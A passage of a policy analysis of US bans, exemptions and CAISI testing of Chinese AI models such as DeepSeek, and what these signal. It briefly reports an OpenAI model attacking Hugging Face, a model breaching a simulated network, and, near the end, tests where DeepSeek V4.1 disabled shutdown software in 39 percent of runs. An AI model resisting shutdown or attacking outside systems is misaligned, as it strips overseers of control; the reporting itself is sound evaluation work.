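An exemption can also slow evaluation if it leaves out the agency that does the testing. The drone act lets the secretaries of Defense, State and Homeland Security and the Attorney General allow use of banned drones in the national interest for limited purposes that include research, testing and evaluation, according to PolicyRisk's *Prohibition on Operation of Covered Unmanned Aircraft Systems From Covered Foreign Entities*. Rupprecht Law explains that a few other bodies have their own exemptions and that the remaining agency heads must obtain waivers. The list of four officials omits the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI. If Congress copied this list into an AI ban without adding CAISI, the government's main civilian testers would have to apply for waivers.

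**Isolated test networks.** A network with no connection to the agency's ordinary systems or the internet addresses most of a security officer's objections to downloaded weights. The Pentagon had to set up a task force on such environments by April 2026. In July, NIST announced a "sequestered testbed" for evaluation, but it seems intended to protect the test questions rather than the government's computers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes grading models on exclusive data, which would keep developers from training on the test.

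Testers need to prove that the test network is isolated. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, so a security officer has good reason to check for unexpected routes out of the network before approving tests of hacking agents. For a closed model, the developer would also have to agree to install it on the network.

The official who grants waivers could approve a standard protocol of tests and precautions once, then review only requests to depart from it. A small change by Interior in March 2021 shows how useful this can be. It widened its definition of emergency flights to include work on natural hazards such as volcanoes and floods. The Geological Survey could then count its training for that work as emergency preparation, and it kept its trained pilots while the other three bureaus lost some of theirs.

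A protocol would also ease the bottleneck FDD describes, since the few qualified reviewers could spend their time on unusual requests. The clear timelines FDD calls for would help with those requests only if missing a deadline had a consequence. For example, tests on an isolated machine could be approved automatically when a reviewer misses the deadline, while tests that contact the developer's servers would still need written approval.

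An outside laboratory may already have the staff and computers that CAISI lacks. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build tests like its chemistry benchmark in other fields, but that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale sells services to AI developers, which is another reason not to leave the conclusions to the company.

The agency may also need to keep its questions secret from the laboratory. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI agreed in March 2026 to work with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. If these methods work, an outside body could run a test without reading the sensitive parts.

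An American contractor working for a federal agency may still need a waiver to use DeepSeek, but UK AISI does not, because American staff bans don't bind a British government body. UK AISI could test a new DeepSeek model while CAISI waited for CISA's answer on a waiver, and the two institutes already have an agreement to share research and testing. But UK AISI would choose its own priorities, and American agencies could not share with it every classified question they wanted answered.

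## What bans, exemptions and test results signal

An action is a signal if it leads others to infer something about a product's risk or a government's intentions, even if officials didn't intend it to. An agency may bar DeepSeek only to protect its own files, but a bank manager who reads about the ban may conclude that banks should avoid DeepSeek too. That conclusion would be sensible for the app but may be a mistake for model weights that the bank runs itself.

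The table lists inferences that six audiences might draw, rightly or wrongly.

| Audience | From a ban | From a testing exemption or a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The product is dangerous, or their employer wants to look tough | Specialists can handle it safely, or the rule is negotiable |
| The public | The app is unsafe at home too | The government may be about to approve it |
| Companies | Using it could cost them government contracts | It is good enough to consider, or has faults they must fix |
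| Allies | They should probably ban it as well | There is evidence they can ask to see |
| The developer | The government is hostile whatever the product does | Fixing the faults might help |
| Courts | Officials believed the supplier was a threat | Officials may not have believed it |

### Whether testing makes a banned product look acceptable

People are used to governments testing medicines before allowing their sale, so someone who hears that a government has tested DeepSeek may assume the government is considering approving it. Many people will also hear about the test but never learn the result. If people make that assumption, testing a banned product makes some of them more willing to use it.

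The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, was also worried about White House plans to review new American models before release. It asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim and "still receives the government's green light" would remain liable for the damage. Those developers would submit their models voluntarily and could advertise the outcome. By contrast, DeepSeek didn't ask CAISI to test its models and didn't need CAISI's permission to release them, so the tests are harder to mistake for approval.

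What a test signals also depends on the content of the report. NIST's first announcement about DeepSeek was openly critical, with "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title. According to a commentary in Semafor, there is "little expectation" that anyone can truly certify an AI model as safe.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) listed among its key findings that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than other models of similar ability. A company looking for a cheap model could read this favourable finding as a recommendation, even though the department had barred the developer's products from its own equipment.

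Without government tests, companies would have very little information about the safety of these models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The developers may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Still, a government's test may provide the only safety results a buyer can read for a Chinese model. Having no test would probably do more harm than a few people mistaking the test for approval.

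The argument is stronger when the testing agency might adopt the product. The Energy Department's laboratories studied DeepSeek partly to see what the department could use, so it would have been correct to infer that approval was possible.

### Whether visible exemptions weaken a ban

A staff ban relies on employees obeying it when nobody is watching, because network blocks can't catch every copy of a model. Employees are more likely to obey if they believe the product is dangerous and the rule applies to everyone. An exemption shows that the rule doesn't apply to everyone, and may lead employees to think the danger is exaggerated. They may then ignore the ban or ask for their own exemptions.

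However, most people understand that specialists sometimes handle dangerous things, and don't assume anthrax is harmless because a government laboratory keeps some. Employees can even learn more about the danger from an exemption's conditions than from the ban itself. If a colleague may open DeepSeek's app only on a separate device with no official data on it, they can tell that the worry is about data.

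That defence works for testing but less well for the exemptions for "mission-critical functions" in several American texts. Staff can infer from these exemptions that the product is sometimes useful enough to justify the risk, and most offices think their own work is critical.

There seems to be no published study of whether exemptions make civil servants less obedient. Keeping an exemption secret would prevent any such effect only until somebody revealed it. The NSA's reported use of Mythos, for example, came out in April 2026, when two sources told Axios' *Scoop* about it. One of them said that others in the Pentagon were using the model too. The Pentagon, which had told its employees to remove Anthropic's products, declined to comment. Those employees learned from the press, without explanation, that some colleagues had a newer one. The NSA's British counterparts had said openly that they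 had access through UK AISI.

### Whether a government can fairly test what it has banned

Officials who have banned a product would be embarrassed if their own testers found it harmless, and they control the testers' budget, leadership and publications. The testers make many choices that outsiders can't easily check, such as which tasks to set, which competitors to include and which results to emphasise. They could favour the ban in these choices without noticing, so readers have some reason to distrust the findings.

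The best reply is that a motive for bias doesn't make a result false. If testers publish their methods and anyone can download the model, other people can repeat much of the work. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation is a good test case for both sides of this argument because its political presentation was unusually blunt.

#### How politicians used the 2025 report

The second paragraph of NIST's announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praising a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The word "adversary" was already in official use. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to assess adversaries' systems, and American laws class China as a foreign adversary. But the word describes the developer's country, so no test result could change it. Readers who see it before the results may reasonably suspect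 that the Commerce Department had already made up its mind.

Representative Darin LaHood, a sponsor of the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, hoped the report would win the bill more support from both parties, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, told Axios that the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids". LaHood could fairly cite the results as a reason for caution about DeepSeek's models, but CAISI had not tested the app, so the results provide little evidence about the data collection that prompted most bans.

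Some of the exaggeration came from how NIST summarised the numbers. It announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. According to the underlying rates TechRepublic gives for one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. An American using the model in English would therefore see about twice as many such narratives as with an American model, but still few.

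Journalists then simplified the findings further. *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the American models won "in all tests" and cost about 35 percent less. NIST had claimed a lead on "almost every" benchmark and had reported the cost saving for only one American model.

#### Eric Hartford's criticism

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes open models with few refusals, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" within weeks of its release, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025). He has an interest in the reputation of open models, but his objections are specific enough to check.

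He complained that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce. CAISI keeps some questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers, and Scale AI's head of policy gave FedScoop the same reason for withholding Scale's chemistry questions. Secrecy means the public has to trust the tester. But the American lead didn't depend on secret questions, since Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, and V3.1 scored 54.8.

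Hartford also said, incorrectly, that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which Hartford mentions as easy to jailbreak. He still has a point, because one American open model is too few to show how much of DeepSeek's weakness comes from being Chinese and how much from being open. CAISI's later figures also show that the American lead came from closed models. Of the eight benchmarks CAISI listed in December 2025, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six and lost only on the two cyber tests. A company that wanted open weights would draw a different conclusion from those scores than Lutnick did.

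CAISI compared how much DeepSeek and an American model cost to do the same tasks about equally well. This cost depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as their price, so a model with cheap tokens can be expensive if it writes at length. Hartford mistook CAISI's test for a comparison of price per token, and wrote that CAISI had "allegedly" found DeepSeek more expensive and had given no method. His suspicion of the headline was still reasonable, because the result depends heavily on the tasks and on which American model the testers pick.

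The prices that CAISI published in 2026 show how much the task matters. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output for V4 Pro. OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If both models used the same number of tokens, V4 Pro would be cheaper when

1.74 × input + 3.48 × output < 0.75 × input + 4.50 × output,

which means when the input is less than about 1.03 times the output. V4 Pro would therefore win on a short question with a long answer and lose on a long document with a short summary. These are also the developers' own prices, so they don't tell a company what it would pay to run the weights on its own machines.

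Hartford's main accusation was that NIST had deliberately blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its weights. NIST's announcement did not claim that the weights transmit data or contain a backdoor, so he was attacking a claim it hadn't made. But it also didn't explain that CAISI had left the app out. One sentence saying so might have kept people online from taking the report to mean, as Hartford says they did, that downloading the weights was dangerous.

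Finally, he asked why only Chinese bias counts as a security risk. CAISI asked American models the same questions about China, but it did not test any model for bias toward Washington's views. The White House had ordered tests only for bias toward Beijing's views.

#### What CAISI published later

CAISI doesn't appear to have answered Hartford directly. It came closest in the V4 Pro report, where it said it had not chosen its benchmarks by their results and explained how it had picked GPT-5.4 mini for the cost comparison.

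CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, which it probably wouldn't have done if it existed only to justify bans. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival, and NIST judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

Its later announcements on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not quote Lutnick. He commented on the Kimi K3 report separately, in a post reproduced on Damus (2026), a social media service, saying that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". This was accurate, but TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) drew attention to a different part of the same results. The model had broken through the whole simulated network in one attempt out of ten, which is more important for a defender to know than the model's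 rank.

A more serious doubt concerns what CAISI isn't allowed to publish. Its public reports were paused in June 2026 amid worries that advanced models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal. CAISI has continued to publish assessments of Chinese models. These describe the Chinese models' weaknesses in detail and use American models mostly as the standard of comparison, so the published series would be one-sided even if each report were fair.

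Critics of China have also complained about missing results. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for both, as Khanna (2026) pointed out. The plan calls for publication only "as appropriate", so the department may not have violated it, but the missing findings make it harder to believe that CAISI alone decides what to release.

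Senator Ted Budd defended CAISI's right to publish partly because its DeepSeek reports help businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd, 2026). His support may help CAISI, but it also gives a small organisation with an uncertain budget a reason to keep finding such platforms unsafe. There is no evidence that its staff have acted on that incentive. CAISI's measurements are more trustworthy than the politicians' summaries of them, but the riskiest assumption is that it has published everything important.

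### Using a supplier while calling it a security risk

The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk but kept using its models, even in operations against Iran. Officials who believed that a supplier might sabotage their systems would keep its products out of anything sensitive. On this argument, Pentagon officials either didn't believe their own claim or thought the risk was small.

A risk can be real and still worth taking for a while. An army can't replace its software immediately, and an agency might use a model for one job where a failure would do little harm but not for others. Officials can also accept a danger from a very useful product that they would not accept from an ordinary one. Axios reported that organisations with access to Mythos mostly used it to look for security holes in their own systems.

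The two courts in Anthropic's case treated this kind of inconsistency differently because they applied different laws. In California, continuing to negotiate with Anthropic counted against the Pentagon, because section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

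The majority in Washington held that the 2018 supply chain law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The danger that Claude will refuse a necessary task grows as the Pentagon relies more on it. The Pentagon's continued use of Claude is therefore consistent with the claim that Anthropic is a supply chain risk, and may even be a reason for it.

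New uses are harder to defend, especially since Hegseth had skipped the usual notice on the grounds that the matter was urgent. If the NSA began using Mythos in April, as sources told Axios, someone in the department evidently thought the new model's benefits outweighed that urgency.

Testing doesn't create the same contradiction. In May 2026, a spokesperson said CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing" under renegotiated terms (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI's testers don't rely on Claude to defend anything, and a government that thinks a supplier is dangerous has an extra reason to test its products. But most of the public won't notice which department did what, and may lump CAISI's tests together with the NSA's use of Mythos.

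The NSA's use of Claude would not excuse a Pentagon contractor that broke its contract by using Claude too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology as well.

Other AI developers may infer that they could also be designated if they restrict what the military does with their models. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, although the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said their ruling "completely validates" the department's position.

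### Whether bans change behaviour outside government

Use of DeepSeek grew after the bans. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. The company's V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week after its release on 17 October 2026. It handled about 33.6 trillion tokens, according to figures from the Chinese testing group Fangcun AI in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The Department of Homeland Security published its order against DeepSeek that week.

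Other Chinese models have had mixed success. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. The Commerce email named DeepSeek but not Moonshot, so that ban doesn't explain Kimi's lower downloads.

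None of this shows that the bans had no effect. Measuring their effect would require knowing what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. Suppose DeepSeek had one million downloads in January 2025 and 11 million by September, but would have had 13 million without the bans. The bans would then have prevented two million downloads, about 15 percent of the 13 million, even though downloads grew elevenfold.

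The figures are also poorly suited to the question. They cover the whole world, while each ban applied in one country. DeepSeek released R1 only days before the first bans, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare with. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because one company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, while a research group may download it many times. And staff bans are meant to keep a product off government systems, so they might succeed even if everyone else keeps using it.

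A better study would compare similar companies in two countries that acted at different times. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech government acted in July. Suppose that between those dates, use of DeepSeek grew by 20 percent among Australian companies and by 50 percent among Czech ones. The difference of 30 percentage points would be a rough estimate of how much the Australian ban, as a signal to business, slowed that growth. This assumes that use would otherwise have grown equally fast in both countries. The data would be hard to get, because companies that run the weights themselves don't have to tell anyone.

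Price probably affects companies' choice of model more than a ban on government staff using it does. According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on an independent index. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor for a joint report, and also put cost among the main reasons for adoption.

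The two committees compare this with the history of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that Huawei's equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker. The committees use this history to argue for firmer action on AI, but it does suggest that a warning alone may not stop companies from buying a much cheaper product. A company that takes a warning about DeepSeek seriously may also use a product without knowing that it contains DeepSeek's weights.

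Test results may also change fewer minds than testers hope. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, observes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up. She thinks perceived threat explains this better than benchmarks do. She may be too hard on Washington, since a country can be behind and still be catching up. CAISI's estimates of the gap fell from about eight months in May 2026 to about six in July.

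### Ways to limit misreading

Published criteria for exemptions would help staff and courts most. Without revealing what it tested, an agency could state who may test a banned product, for what purpose and with which precautions, and report each year how many exemptions it had granted. Staff would then see that colleagues weren't ignoring the rule, and a judge could tell testing the product from relying on it. But published criteria don't help if officials use the product for other work, as the Pentagon reportedly did with Mythos. Applicants also learn from the criteria which words to put in a request.

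Stating the purpose of a test takes little effort. For DeepSeek, CAISI could have written that it had tested the weights but not the app, that the results were not an approval of either for government use, and that the department's ban was based on separate concerns about data. NIST now does part of this. In the scope section of its full report on GLM-5.2, it explains that CAISI meant to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare it with leading models from both countries. But many people will read only a headline, and a minister can still describe the results however he likes.

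Agencies should also explain why they withdraw public information about testing. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. Outsiders could take the removal as a sign of a policy change, a quarrel or a clerical error.

Testing every model by the same methods is the best answer to the charge of unfairness. CAISI already gives American and Chinese models the same tasks and budgets, but it would also need to publish its results for both under the same rules. CAISI could also make the censorship test fairer by asking every model about subjects that embarrass the government of its home country. Tom's Hardware noted that no standard test of this kind existed, so CAISI would have to develop one and let others criticise it.

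The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report. An early warning would help companies, but CAISI, the department's AI testing center, needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. A deadline that applied only to Chinese models would also look like a search for faults. The translation's introduction already says that the think tank uses various "security threats" to lobby for suppressing China. Testing all models by the same methods won't persuade an editor who believes that, but it might persuade companies and governments in other countries.

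Joint tests with allies make it harder for one government to slant the results. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they called their findings preliminary and explained how their simulated network differed from a real one. British officials also had no obvious reason to help Lutnick claim an American victory. But the two institutes share software and their governments are close, so a sceptic in Beijing or São Paulo may not consider them independent of each other. Running separate tests and comparing the results would be more convincing than a joint test, but would cost more.

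Evidence from the developer's own country would persuade some of those sceptics. Fangcun AI, which is based in Beijing and says it took no money from DeepSeek, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. It found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several respects. But The Straits Times reports that in 39 percent of tests, the model disabled the shutdown software after a warning that shutdown was imminent, compared with 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun used DeepSeek's API and studied different behaviour from CAISI, so its results don't confirm CAISI's. If the two groups ran the same tests on the same American and Chinese models and got similar results, those results would be much harder for readers in either country to dismiss as propaganda.
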